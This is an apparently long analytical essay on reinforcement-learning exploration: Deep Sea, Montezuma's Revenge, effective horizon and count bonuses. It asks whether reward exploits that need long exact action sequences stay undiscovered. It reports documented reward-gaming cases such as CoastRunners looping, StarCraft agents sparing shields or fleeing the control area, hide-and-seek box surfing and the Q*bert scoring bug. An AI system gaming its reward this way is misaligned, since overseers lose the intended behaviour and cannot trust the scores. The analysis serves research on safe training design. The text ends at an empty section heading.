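Researchers knew that undirected search was difficult well before deep learning. *Probabilistic Exploration in Planning while Learning* (2013) credits a 1991 analysis by Whitehead with showing that random walks and Boltzmann exploration can take exponential time, especially where actions have uncertain results. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) describes a related result that Koenig and Simmons published in 1993 for Q-learning with all estimates initially at zero, in tasks where actions have predictable results. When only the goal gives a reward, learning time can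 grow exponentially with the number of states. When the agent loses a point for every step until it reaches the goal, the number of steps grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, because the agent starts avoiding what it has already tried, as with penalties in the lock.

Researchers now often test exploration methods on Deep Sea, an example from Osband and colleagues that shows the same problem. The agent starts at the top left of an $N \times N$ grid and at every step moves down one row and either left or right. A chest at the bottom right holds either treasure, with a reward of $1$, or a bomb, with a reward of $-1$, and the agent must go right at every step to open it. Each move right along this route gives a reward of $-0.01/N$, so the early evidence favours going left.

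If the agent chooses between the two actions at random, it opens the chest with probability $2^{-N}$ in each episode. With 50 rows, it would need $2^{50}$ episodes on average, or about 1.1 quadrillion (the paper's figure of over a quintillion is too high). An epsilon-greedy agent is even less likely to reach the chest once the small penalty for going right has taught it to go left along the whole route. With $\epsilon=0.1$, it then goes right only one time in 20, so ten rows would take about 10 trillion episodes on average, compared with 1,024 for uniform random play.

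An agent that assumes there is treasure until it learns otherwise needs at most $N$ episodes, because it moves right wherever it knows which action does so, and in each episode it learns that action for at least one more square. With a count bonus or the ability to return to a stored state, the numbers of attempts needed for successive stages can also add up instead of multiplying.

Efficient exploration in Deep Sea requires the agent to value what it could learn several moves later. Osband and colleagues also consider an agent that tries an action only if it expects a good reward or expects to learn something from that action immediately. Once this agent has learned what both actions do in the first square, it has nothing more to learn there, and going right carries a small penalty. It therefore stops going right and never opens the chest.

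A more general bound comes from Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. They define a quantity $\alpha$ that measures how easily an exploring agent can discover that its current policy is not the best. Roughly, it is the improvement that another policy offers, divided by $\sqrt{c}$, where $c$ measures how much more often that policy visits the relevant states than the exploring agent does. The number of episodes needed grows in proportion to $1/\alpha^2$. For epsilon-greedy and episodes of $H$ steps, $\alpha$ is never smaller than

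$$\left(\frac{\epsilon}{A}\right)^{H/2}$$

times the difference in value between the best policy and the current one. At worst, then, the number of episodes grows like $(A/\epsilon)^H$. For the twelve-stage lock that is $180^{12}$, the same $10^{27}$ as in the direct calculation.

The worst case does not apply when partial progress earns reward, because the definition requires only a better policy, not the best one. If each correct key earned a twelfth of the reward, a policy with only the first key right would be an improvement that the agent could easily find, and $1/\alpha^2$ would fall from $10^{27}$ to under 30,000.

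Someone who designs a learning method wants it to work on every problem, so a single family of problems on which it takes exponential time is a serious defect. The chain and Deep Sea are such families for random exploration, and they were not designed to show that anything is safe. A safety argument has to show that learning is slow for the particular exploit in question. A designer who wants to rely on the chain and Deep Sea therefore has to show that the exploit has the same structure, which is difficult if nobody has discovered it yet.

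### The first key in Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known practical case is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an explorer moves through rooms full of traps. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Sasikumar, 2017) describes the moves needed to collect the first reward, a golden key. The player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a raised platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump over an enemy and climb a third ladder to the key. The key is part of the intended game, not an exploit, but reaching it tests how well random exploration finds a long series of moves with no reward on the way.

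DQN, a 2015 program that combined Q-learning with a deep neural network, explored with epsilon-greedy and scored zero after 200 million frames of training. It chose an action every fourth frame, so it made 50 million decisions, the same number as in the calculation above. Several later methods in Sasikumar's comparison also scored zero after 200 million frames. Gorila, a version of DQN that ran on many machines in parallel, averaged 4 points.

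OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* explains the difficulty of getting the key by multiplying the chance of getting down the first ladder by the chance of getting down the rope, and so on through the second ladder, the skull and the last ladder. Liu and Brunskill add that death sends the player back to the starting point, as a wrong move does in the chain. They contrast this with Pong, where play also restarts but from more varied positions.

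The route is still much less exact than the lock. Uniformly random play gets the first reward about once in half a million steps. With 18 joystick actions, that is between the odds of choosing four exact actions in a row, about 1 in 105,000, and five, about 1 in 1.9 million. The player makes far more than five moves on the way to the key, but many of them don't have to be exact. Hesitating on a ladder or climbing back a little only loses time, but mistiming the jump over the skull kills the player.

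At that rate, DQN could well have reached the key once or twice during the nearly random play at the start of training. Its score of zero is therefore weak evidence that it never reached the key, since it may have done so too rarely to learn from it.

The result no longer reflects what reinforcement learning can do. In 2016, *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, by Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, reported that most published agents averaged close to zero on the game. Two methods with better exploration then improved on this. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* reported that one exceeded average human performance, and in November 2018 Stanley and Clune's *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* announced that the other had solved the game.

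Epsilon-greedy was only part of the obstacle. As a baseline for his own method, Sasikumar trained an agent with SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, using epsilon-greedy exploration and no novelty bonus. The agent worked from a fixed set of features describing the relative positions of coloured shapes on the screen. It learned to fetch the key consistently after an average of about 20 million frames, and after 100 million it averaged 399.5 points. It rarely left the first room, and when it did, it walked into the laser beams in the next room and died.

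The SARSA agent and DQN differed in too many ways to tell what caused the difference in their results. But both explored with epsilon-greedy, and the SARSA agent learned to get the key even though it had half as much training. A designer who had taken DQN's score as proof that random exploration could not reach the key would have been wrong.

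## Exploits that random exploration finds

Some of the best-known exploits from real training runs need only a few unusual actions. Others last a long time but earn reward along the way, so the agent can learn them in pieces. Neither kind is much like the twelve-key overwrite, so they test two premises of the safety argument, that the exploit needs a long exact sequence and that no intermediate reward leads the agent towards it.

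### Circling for targets

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, though most people would take the goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect success in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, even though its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way.

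OpenAI describes only the finished behaviour, but the scoring suggests how the agent learned it. The agent probably first hit a target by accident. Targets lie along the route, so a boat that steers almost at random will eventually hit one, and training strengthens the steering that preceded the hit. In the lagoon, three targets are close together. A boat that drifts in and keeps turning may hit all three, and if it is still turning when the first one reappears, it collects another reward. From then on, a slightly better-timed circle earns slightly more per lap, so small random variations in steering are enough to perfect it.

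The exploit can take a very large number of actions, since the boat can circle until the game ends. But each time the boat returns to the same place and the targets are back, the game is in nearly the same state as before, so the policy selects nearly the same actions. The agent therefore only has to discover one lap, which it can do one target at a time. The safety argument depends on how many new actions the agent has to find before its next reward, and this may be very few even when the behaviour lasts for thousands of steps.

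DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, meaning a reward given on the way to a goal to make the goal easier to learn. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. A potential-based reward assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to every state, such as the boat's progress round the course, and pays the agent the change in that number. Without discounting, a loop that starts and ends in state $s_0$ then earns

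$$[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)]+[\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)]+\dots+[\Phi(s_0)-\Phi(s_{n-1})]=0,$$

so circling gains nothing. The targets in the lagoon pay a positive amount on every lap. Designers add intermediate rewards because random exploration struggles without them, and a badly chosen one can help the agent to an exploit just as it was meant to help with the task.

### Two exploits in StarCraft

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, each learning agent controls one unit in a small battle. Dharna and colleagues collected first-hand accounts of two exploits from its early development. Mikayel Samvelyan described agents that were rewarded for reducing enemies' hit points or shield points. Protoss enemies regain their shields over time, so the agents learned to spare Protoss units they could have destroyed, let the shields recover, and then damage them again.

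The early accident here was probably a botched attack. Untrained agents fire irregularly, so they will sometimes hit a unit and then leave it alone long enough to recover. Killing a unit with 100 hit points and 50 shield points without a pause earns reward for 150 points of damage. Letting the shield recover fully once raises this to 200, and every further recovery adds another 50. A slightly later kill therefore always earns more damage reward, and the agents can move gradually towards not killing the unit at all. They don't need a long sequence of new actions, because ordinary reward teaches them to fire and random exploration already makes them stop now and then.

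Jakob Foerster recounts that, in the first experiments without reward shaping, the agents learned to run out of the simulator's "field of control". Control of their units then passed back to the ordinary computer player built into StarCraft II, which was fairly competent and fought the battle for them. The rewards were rising, so the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight until they looked at the behaviour.

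Without shaping, the intended task is a hard exploration problem, because several agents acting almost at random have to win by chance before they learn anything. Dharna and colleagues point out that the intended solution needed both precise control of each unit and coordination between them, and that leaving the area was easier than either. A unit can wander towards the edge, turn back and try again, like the agent in the corridor, and no single move has to be right. If some units strayed across the boundary and the built-in player won, training would have reinforced the moves that took them there.

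The safety argument depends on the assumption that the agent will find the task before the exploit. In this case the exploit was easier to find, and poor exploration made the problem worse by keeping the agents from finding the intended way to win. The designers removed the exploit by changing what happened at the boundary, which would have worked however the agents explored.

### Distance from the current policy

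An agent that explores by randomly deviating from its current policy tends to stay near the path that policy takes. Dabney and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that starts in the middle of the top edge of an open grid and whose greedy policy goes straight down. With epsilon at 0.5 or less, the agent is extremely unlikely to leave a narrow band around that path. Even an agent that acts entirely at random needs many steps to reach the bottom corners. The agent is therefore unlikely to find an exploit well outside the band, but this can change once learning moves the path.

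Intermediate rewards can move it all the way to a remote exploit. Suppose that each of the twelve keys that overwrite the score earned a small reward of its own. An epsilon-greedy agent with $\epsilon=0.1$ and a wrong greedy key at every stage needs 180 attempts on average to find the first key. If it stores its estimates in a table, one reward can make that key greedy. To find the next, it has to repeat $j$ keys that it has already learned, each with probability 0.906, and make a single new departure. The expected number of attempts for the whole sequence is

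$$180\sum_{j=0}^{11}\left(\frac{1}{0.906}\right)^{j}\approx 4{,}000,$$

whereas an agent that is paid only for the last key would need about $10^{27}$ attempts to enter the sequence once. The sequence has the same length in both cases and is just as exact.

An exploit that begins where good play ends needs no rewards of its own to lead the agent to it, because the rewards for the ordinary task do that. If an exploit requires 100 exact moves of competent play and then one odd move, an untrained agent has practically no chance of performing it. Once the agent has learned the 100 moves, it performs the exploit in about one episode in 3.7 million with $\epsilon=0.1$, because random actions nearly always interrupt the sequence, and in about one in 4,600 with $\epsilon=0.01$. The lower $\epsilon$ makes the odd move ten times rarer, but the agent reaches the right place so much more often that the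 exploit becomes nearly 800 times as likely.

Lowering epsilon during training therefore makes an exploit that takes several odd moves in a row much harder to find, but it can expose one that takes a single odd move after a long stretch of skilled play. A designer who looks for exploits early in training, or with a weak agent, thus learns little about which ones a skilled agent will find.

### Opponents that keep raising the difficulty

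Training against an opponent can create intermediate steps that no designer wrote. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders received a reward of 1 when all were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. For the first 40 per cent of each 240-step episode, the seekers could not move and neither team received a reward. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but they were not directly rewarded for doing this or for exploring.

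At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls, and within another 10 million the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the play area before building their shelter. The researchers expected the contest to end there. But by 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, and "surf" it to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes as well.

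Surfing worked because the simulated agents could apply a force to themselves whether or not they were standing on the ground, so an agent holding the box beneath it could move itself and the box together. This is a borderline reward exploit, because surfing seekers still found the hiders, which was the goal of the game. Dharna and colleagues report a clearer exploit from an early version without boundaries, in which the hiders took hold of a wall and ran away behind it forever.

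Surfing would have been pointless at the start, when the hiders were standing in the open. Once the hiders built shelters, the seekers had a reason to get over walls, and they learned to climb using ramps. When the hiders locked the ramps away, the seekers lost their usual way in but already knew how to climb and how to move objects. They still had to combine these skills in a new way to surf, but this was a much smaller step than it would have been for untrained agents. No human rewarded any of these stages separately, and each new strategy earned reward because of what the other team had just learned.

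The seekers still needed 380 million episodes, or about 91 billion time steps, to discover surfing. More than 240 million of those episodes came after the ramp defence, so poor exploration may well have delayed the discovery considerably. In real time, however, the delay was short. Baker and colleagues report that their default set-up reached the ramp defence in 34 hours, after 132 million episodes, and at that speed 380 million episodes take about four days. Scale also mattered, because training never reached the ramp defence when they cut the experience used for each update to a quarter of the default or less.

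### The Q*bert bug

So far the exploits have been either easy to stumble on or approachable in stages. A bug in the Atari game Q*bert is harder to explain in this way. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks on eight Atari games with an evolution strategy, a method that makes random changes to a network and keeps the changes that score well. In each round, their program made 798 copies of the current network and added random noise to all 1.7 million parameters of each copy. Every copy played one episode, and the program then moved the current network towards the 50 best:

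$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\sigma\sum_{j=1}^{50} w_j\,\varepsilon_j,$$

where $\varepsilon_j$ is the noise in the $j$-th best copy, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $w_j$ is a weight that depends only on rank. The method keeps no record of what the copies have tried, and the size of the noise was effectively fixed, so this is undirected exploration.

In Q*bert, the player hops around a set of platforms. One trained network completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. Instead of moving on to the second level, the game made the platforms blink and rapidly awarded points, until the score approached a million at the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why the game did this.

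The network failed to do this and scored low in 22 of 30 evaluation games, which differed only in their starting conditions. The three training runs at this setting averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points. Eight games near a million and 22 ordinary ones would average roughly 263,000, so it seems that one of the three runs found the bug. With about a fifth of the training time, no run had averaged more than 8,000 points.

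A designer could hardly have foreseen this exploit, which came after a whole level of play and a series of jumps with no obvious purpose. But it was found partly because it was close to the current policy. The network had already learned to complete the first level by earning ordinary points, so every slightly altered copy of it got close to the bug.

The type of noise probably matters more. Each copy always took the action its network rated highest, so all the exploration came from the altered parameters. A single draw of noise could therefore produce a long and peculiar series of jumps, so the usual formula for $k$ independent random actions does not apply. Every round tried 798 draws.

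Nobody knows how exact the jumps had to be. If many different patterns triggered the bug, it was easier to find than it looks. The way the method learns is some evidence that many did. The best copy in a round receives about 8 per cent of the total weight, however far it outscores the next one, so one lucky copy can move the network only part of the way towards its own behaviour. For the exploit to last, other noisy copies probably had to keep finding it, which would be unlikely if only one precise set of parameters worked.

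The same method that found an obscure bug in Q*bert failed at much simpler things. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it learned to dive to the bottom and shoot left and right, but it never learned to deal with its falling oxygen, so it soon died. In Enduro, a driving game, it stayed in the middle of the road and bounced off the cars in front. Failure on a task is therefore poor evidence that a method will also miss exploits, because finding an exploit may require quite different changes to the current policy than solving the task does.

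This result comes from a single run on one of eight games, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens, and it concerns parameter noise, not epsilon-greedy. It does disprove the general claim that undirected exploration never finds obscure exploits.

Another Q*bert network learned a trick that is easier to explain. It jumped off the platforms when an enemy was right beside it, and the enemy followed it over the edge. Killing the enemy earned enough points to win back the lost life, so the network stopped trying to finish the level and kept repeating the jump. As in CoastRunners, the agent only had to discover one round of a loop. The loop was possible because the designers let training episodes continue after a death so that the network could learn strategies that span several lives.

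### The effective horizon

In the worst case, random exploration needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the length of the task, yet it often succeeds on tasks hundreds of steps long. To find out why, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, studied 155 deterministic environments from Atari games, Procgen games and MiniGrid puzzles, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. They listed every state in each environment, sometimes tens of millions, to calculate exactly the reward random play would earn.

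They then considered an agent that judges each action by the average reward that follows when it takes that action and plays at random from then on. Always choosing the action with the highest average is optimal in 104 of the 155 environments. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 95 environments, and this strategy is optimal in 80 of them. It is optimal in only 24 of the 60 environments that PPO did not solve.

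Random play is bad at finishing tasks, but it can still work well for comparing first moves. If it earns slightly more on average after a good move than after a bad one, an agent can detect the difference by averaging over enough attempts, even if none of them completes the task.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into a simple algorithm. At the first step, it tries every sequence of $k$ actions, follows each with random play to the end of the episode, and repeats this $m$ times. It keeps the first action of the sequence with the best average and then does the same for the second step, and so on. With $A$ actions and episodes of $T$ steps, this takes $T^2A^k m$ steps of experience, which can also be written as $T^2A^{k+\log_A m}$. The effective horizon is the smallest exponent that works:

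$$H=\min_k\,\bigl(k+\log_A m_k\bigr),$$

where $m_k$ is the smallest number of repetitions that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. Roughly speaking, $H$ is how many steps ahead an agent has to search exhaustively if it leaves the rest to random play. The worst case grows with $A^T$, and this method only with $A^H$.

The first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions, have an effective horizon of at most 10.2. The worst-case formula gives an estimate of about $10^{25}$ steps of experience, and the formula based on the effective horizon gives about 180 million. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million. Across all the environments that PPO solved, the worst-case estimate was typically wrong by a factor of 72 billion and the effective-horizon estimate by a factor of 31. Estimates based on the covering length, the measure that Liu and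 Brunskill used, were typically wrong by a factor of about six million, partly because an agent can often find the best policy without trying every action in every state.

If only one sequence of actions earns any reward, the effective horizon is about as long as the sequence. In the twelve-key overwrite, even after the right first key, random play completes the sequence only about once in 64 trillion attempts, so averaging over random attempts gives almost no information about which first key is right. The safety argument therefore still holds for this kind of exploit.

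Withholding reward until the last step does not keep random exploration from finding an exploit if the final amount still reflects partial success. Laidlaw and colleagues compare an environment where every good action earns a point with one where the agent receives all its points at the end. The effective horizon is equally short in both, because random play continues to the end of the episode and collects the delayed points. An exploit is well protected from discovery only if doing most of it right earns no more, on average, than doing none of it.

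These results concern the best policy under the reward as written. If an exploit yields more reward than the intended task, the exploit is the best policy, and random exploration can find it quickly if the environment has a short effective horizon. A starting policy that already leans towards an exploit, for example because it has learned from human data, can shorten the horizon.

The results don't rule out some protection. In 36 of the 155 environments, neither PPO nor DQN found an optimal policy, although five million steps is a small budget by current standards. A designer can't simply calculate the effective horizon of a new system, because this requires a complete table of its states and rewards. The measure also ignores generalisation, so it may overstate the protection. An agent that applies what it learned in one state to others may need less experience than $H$ implies.

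### Repeating a random action

Repeating each random action for a random number of steps lets epsilon-greedy reach more distant rewards, though its exploration is still undirected. Most repeats are short, but a few are very long. In Deep Sea, the agent must go right at every step to reach the chest. An agent that explores all the time has a one-in-two chance of choosing "right" first and about a 1.2 per cent chance of then repeating it for at least 50 steps. In a 50-row grid, it therefore reaches the chest on average at least once every 160 episodes or so, compared with about once every quadrillion episodes if it chooses a new random action at every step.

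Dabney and colleagues also prove that the amount of experience an agent needs grows only polynomially, not exponentially, with the size of the environment if it explores with multi-step moves that meet two conditions. The moves must be able to take the agent from any state to any other reasonably quickly, and the agent must draw each of them reasonably often. Whether an exploit is remote therefore depends on the moves available to the agent as well as on the environment.

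The method also helped on ordinary benchmarks. Dabney and colleagues measured how far an agent called R2D2 fell short of human scores, on average, across 57 Atari games. Repeating random actions reduced this gap from 0.102 to 0.077, while adding a novelty reward increased it to 0.151. The novelty reward often did better on the games that are hardest to explore but did worse on the others. A developer might therefore adopt the repeating rule just to improve performance and unintentionally bring some distant exploits within the agent's reach.

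The gain depends on each action having much the same effect everywhere. Dabney and colleagues expect the rule to do worse than ordinary epsilon-greedy in a version of Deep Sea where the action that leads right varies randomly between squares, a grid full of mines that end the episode, or a maze that turns every few steps.

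## Count bonuses and pseudo-counts

A record of past attempts can help when repeating a random action fails, as with a lock that needs a different key at every stage. A count bonus turns this record into an intrinsic reward that is largest for what the agent has tried least.

### A reward for trying something new

Let $N(s,a)$ be the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$. The training method adds

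$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}$$

to the reward, where $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. A key earns a bonus of $\beta$ after one try, half of that after four tries and a tenth after a hundred. The square root comes from statistics, because the likely error in an average of $N$ observations shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. The bonus is therefore a rough measure of how much better an action might be than it has looked so far.

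To try something new at the fifth stage, the agent first has to use four familiar keys, which carry only small bonuses themselves. Value estimates solve this problem by passing the bonus backwards. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, describe a method called MBIE-EB, which learns a model of the environment and uses it to compute

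$$\tilde Q(s,a)=\hat R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat T(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}\tilde Q(s',a')+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}.$$

Here $\hat R$ is the average reward the agent has received for the action, $\hat T$ is the share of tries in which the action led to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount. The sum raises the value of any action that leads to a state with a large bonus. An action the agent has never tried gets the highest value any action could have. The agent always takes the action with the highest value, so it explores without choosing at random.

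Suppose a lock has ten stages with 18 keys at each, and opening it gives a reward of 1. Let $\gamma$ be 0.99 and $\beta$ be 0.05, and let every untried key have a value of 1. A wrong key ends the attempt, so its value drops to 0.05 after one try. The right first key leads to a stage with 18 untried keys, each worth 1. That makes it worth 0.99 plus its bonus, so on the next attempt the agent uses it again and tries a new key at the second stage.

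As long as the furthest stage reached has an untried key, the path to that stage is worth at least $0.99^9$, or about 0.91, far more than any key that has failed. The agent therefore never repeats a failed key. Of the 180 stage-key pairs, 170 are wrong, so the agent opens the lock by its 171st attempt at the latest. Uniform random choice needs $18^{10}$ attempts on average, or about 3.6 trillion. Adding two stages multiplies that average by 324 but raises the first agent's maximum by 34 attempts.

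A count bonus helps with the original lock because wrong keys lead to dead ends. An agent with a record of what it has tried can rule out everything behind a wrong key in a single attempt, while a random agent gains nothing from the dead ends. Suppose instead that a wrong key opens a door to another room with 18 keys of its own, and that only one of the 3.6 trillion rooms behind the tenth door holds the reward. A random agent's chance on each attempt is the same as before, but an agent with a count bonus now has trillions of untried keys and no way to tell which are better, so it needs about 1.8 trillion attempts on average. If there are too many different things to try, an agent with a count bonus won't find the exploit, whatever the length of the sequence.

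The record also has to distinguish the stages of the sequence. If the screen looks the same after each of the twelve keys that overwrite the score, the agent counts all twelve stages as one state. It soon tries all 18 keys many times in that state, so the bonus fades before the agent has entered more than a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. Keeping a list of whole sequences instead would only halve the average number of attempts, which is about $10^{15}$ without the list.

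### A guarantee that covers the exploit

Strehl and Littman proved that MBIE-EB learns efficiently in any environment that meets certain conditions. They count the steps at which the agent's policy is worth less than the best possible policy by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, measured from the state the agent is in. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of such steps is at most of the order

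$$\frac{|S|^2|A|}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. The bound is polynomial in the number of states, whereas the worst case for epsilon-greedy is exponential in the length of the task.

The proof depends on optimism, meaning that with high probability the agent's inflated estimates are never lower than the true values of the best policy. If the agent's current plan stays among actions it has tried often enough to model accurately, the plan is worth almost as much as the estimate, so it is close to the best. Otherwise, the plan has a fair chance of leading to an action the agent has tried too rarely. The agent can take such actions only a limited number of times, because each visit adds to the count and the number of state-action pairs is finite.

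As with the effective horizon, the best policy under the reward as written may be an exploit. Suppose that the intended task is worth 5 from some state, an exploit is worth 8, and $\varepsilon$ is 1. A policy that does only the task falls short by 3, which is more than $\varepsilon$, so every step at which the agent follows it counts toward the bound. The theorem that makes a count bonus attractive to designers therefore also implies that, after a limited number of such steps, the agent must be using the exploit or something that earns about as much reward.

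It holds under these conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and actions.
- The agent observes the state, and the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.
- Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount is below 1.
- The bonus is large enough for the size of the environment.

The bound also doesn't limit when the bad steps occur. An agent may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of its environment and start making mistakes only then. Because the comparison starts from the agent's current state, the theorem doesn't cover an exploit that the agent can no longer reach. Strehl and Littman give the example of a first action that leads irreversibly into one of two separate regions. If the exploit lies in the other region, an agent can ignore it for ever without any step counting as a mistake. This protection disappears if the agent restarts from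 the beginning after each episode, because it can then reach the exploit again.

For the ten-stage lock, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the formula gives about $10^{18}$ steps, which is worse than random search. With 30 stages, the estimate grows only ninefold, to about $10^{19}$, while random search needs about $10^{37}$ attempts. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how learning time grows, but not for predicting how long a particular lock would take.

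The figures are so large because the method has to allow for random outcomes. A key that failed once might still work one time in a thousand, so the theorem requires a bonus large enough to keep the agent trying it. For the ten-stage lock, the required $\beta$ is roughly 400, compared with 0.05 in the example. At 400, the agent would have to try a failed key about 160,000 times before its bonus fell to 1, the reward for opening the lock.

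Practitioners therefore rarely use these methods as the theorems prescribe. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) says that they often explore too much and collect little reward for a long time, and that researchers who did run them usually tuned them to settings that the guarantee doesn't cover. R-MAX, a related algorithm, treats every action as maximally rewarding until the agent has tried it a fixed number of times. Rao and Whiteson say that it performs poorly in practice because its early exploration in each state is random.

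None of this protects against the exploit. The agent with $\beta=0.05$ has no guarantee, yet it opens the lock within 171 attempts. A designer who gives up the guarantee for a faster method may also get an agent that finds exploits faster. The first condition offers more protection, because most environments have a finite number of states but far too many to count.

### Counting screens that never repeat

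Bellemare and colleagues used Atari screens reduced to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey, which still allows about $10^{1593}$ possible images. An agent hardly ever sees the same one twice, so nearly every count is zero and nearly every screen earns the same bonus. Sasikumar writes that all unvisited states then look equally uncertain, including those that closely resemble familiar ones.

Bellemare and colleagues solved this with a density model, which learns from past screens how probable any given screen is. Their model predicts each pixel from four neighbouring pixels and multiplies the probabilities, so a screen the agent has never seen can still get a high probability if its parts are familiar.

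To turn probabilities into counts, they look at how much the model changes after one more sight of a screen. Let $\rho$ be the probability it assigns to the screen beforehand, and $\rho'$ the probability it assigns after training on the screen once more. If the model were a simple tally, with $\hat N$ sightings of this screen among $\hat n$ in all, the two would be

$$\rho=\frac{\hat N}{\hat n},\qquad \rho'=\frac{\hat N+1}{\hat n+1}.$$

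The first equation gives $\hat n=\hat N/\rho$. Putting this into the second gives $\rho'(\hat N/\rho+1)=\hat N+1$, and therefore

$$\hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

The pseudo-count is $\rho(1-\rho')/(\rho'-\rho)$. If the agent has seen a screen once in 100 observations, a tally gives $\rho=1/100$ and, after one more sighting, $\rho'=2/101$. The numerator and denominator are both $99/10{,}100$, so the pseudo-count is 1, matching the actual count.

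The formula becomes useful when the model doesn't simply count screens. Suppose the model assigns a screen a probability of 0.01, and seeing the screen raises this only to 0.0101. The pseudo-count is 99, so the screen is treated as familiar even if this exact image has never appeared before. If the probability jumps from 0.0001 to 0.01, the pseudo-count is only 0.01. The method requires that seeing a screen never lowers its probability, since the pseudo-count would otherwise be negative.

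Bellemare and colleagues tested the idea on Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their agent alternated between waiting at the bottom for 250,000 frames and walking up for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero the first time and rose with more crossings, but stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position. This matched the order of the actual visit counts, which by the end were about 140,000 for the start and 1,285 for the top. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the actual counts, but the order and rough proportions are mainly what matter for a bonus.

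The count for the chicken being at the top also rose slightly while it was still waiting, because the two situations look partly alike. A model that generalises can make a new situation seem familiar. An exploit that changes only a few pixels may have a high pseudo-count before the agent has performed it, and so earn only a small bonus. Sasikumar counted combinations of features instead of pixels, using the same features from which his agent estimated values. With this method, an exploit earns a bonus only if it shows up in the features.

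### Montezuma's Revenge with a bonus

Bellemare and colleagues then trained a variant of DQN on five Atari games that epsilon-greedy explores poorly, with and without a bonus of

$$0.05\,(\hat N+0.01)^{-1/2}.$$

The bonus is 0.5 for a completely new screen, about 0.05 for a pseudo-count of 1 and about 0.005 for a pseudo-count of 99. At each frame, there was a 25 per cent chance that the game would repeat the previous action instead of the one the agent chose, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a fixed series of moves.

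The largest gains came in Montezuma's Revenge and Venture. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has 24 rooms, and to leave the first room the player has to fetch the key and go back to open one of two doors. After 50 million frames, the agents without a bonus had seen two rooms, while those with a bonus had seen 15 and averaged 2,461 points. After 100 million frames, half as much training as the DQN that scored zero, the agents with a bonus averaged 3,439 points, and one run consistently reached 6,600.

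The bonus was only partly responsible. The agents also learned partly from the total reward that actually followed an action (the Monte Carlo return), which updates the value of early actions in a long sequence faster than step-by-step updates do when reward is rare. Without the Monte Carlo return, the agent with a bonus still explored far more than the one without, but its value estimates and score soon deteriorated. A count bonus therefore solves the problem of finding a distant reward, but not the problem of learning to collect it reliably.

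The definition of an episode also affected scores. Bellemare and colleagues added the bonus to A3C, a policy-gradient method. On Montezuma's Revenge, this combination averaged 142.5 points when each lost life ended a training episode and 1,127 when episodes continued after a death. A3C without a bonus scored almost nothing.

Across 60 games, the results were less dramatic. A3C did little better than random play in 15 games without the bonus and in 10 with it. In the version with randomly repeated actions, A3C without the bonus had the best score in 26 games, A3C with it in 24, and DQN in eight. The bonus raised the score in Zaxxon from 121 to 7,956, but lowered it in Up 'n Down from 34,363 to 8,706.

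Bellemare and colleagues also sorted the games by how hard they are to explore, and marked eight in which epsilon-greedy finds a "score exploit", a way of maximising the score without achieving the game's stated objective. They include Kangaroo, Road Runner and Up 'n Down. Undirected exploration was enough to find an exploit in more than a tenth of the 60 games. Adding a bonus to A3C raised the score in four of the eight and lowered it in the other four. This is weak evidence about whether the bonus led to more exploits, because A3C doesn't explore by epsilon-greedy and the scores don't show how the agents earned them. But it suggests that a bonus has no consistent effect on exploits that are already easy to find.

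How quickly the bonus fades affects how thoroughly the agent explores. A bonus proportional to $1/\hat N$ drops much faster than one proportional to $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$, and it performed worse across the 60 games after 200 million frames. Bellemare and colleagues suspected that it fell too abruptly. They also cite a proof that no bonus that shrinks as fast as $1/N$ can support a guarantee like MBIE-EB's. An agent with a fast-fading bonus may therefore discover fewer exploits, but also less of the intended task.

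### Rewarding failed predictions

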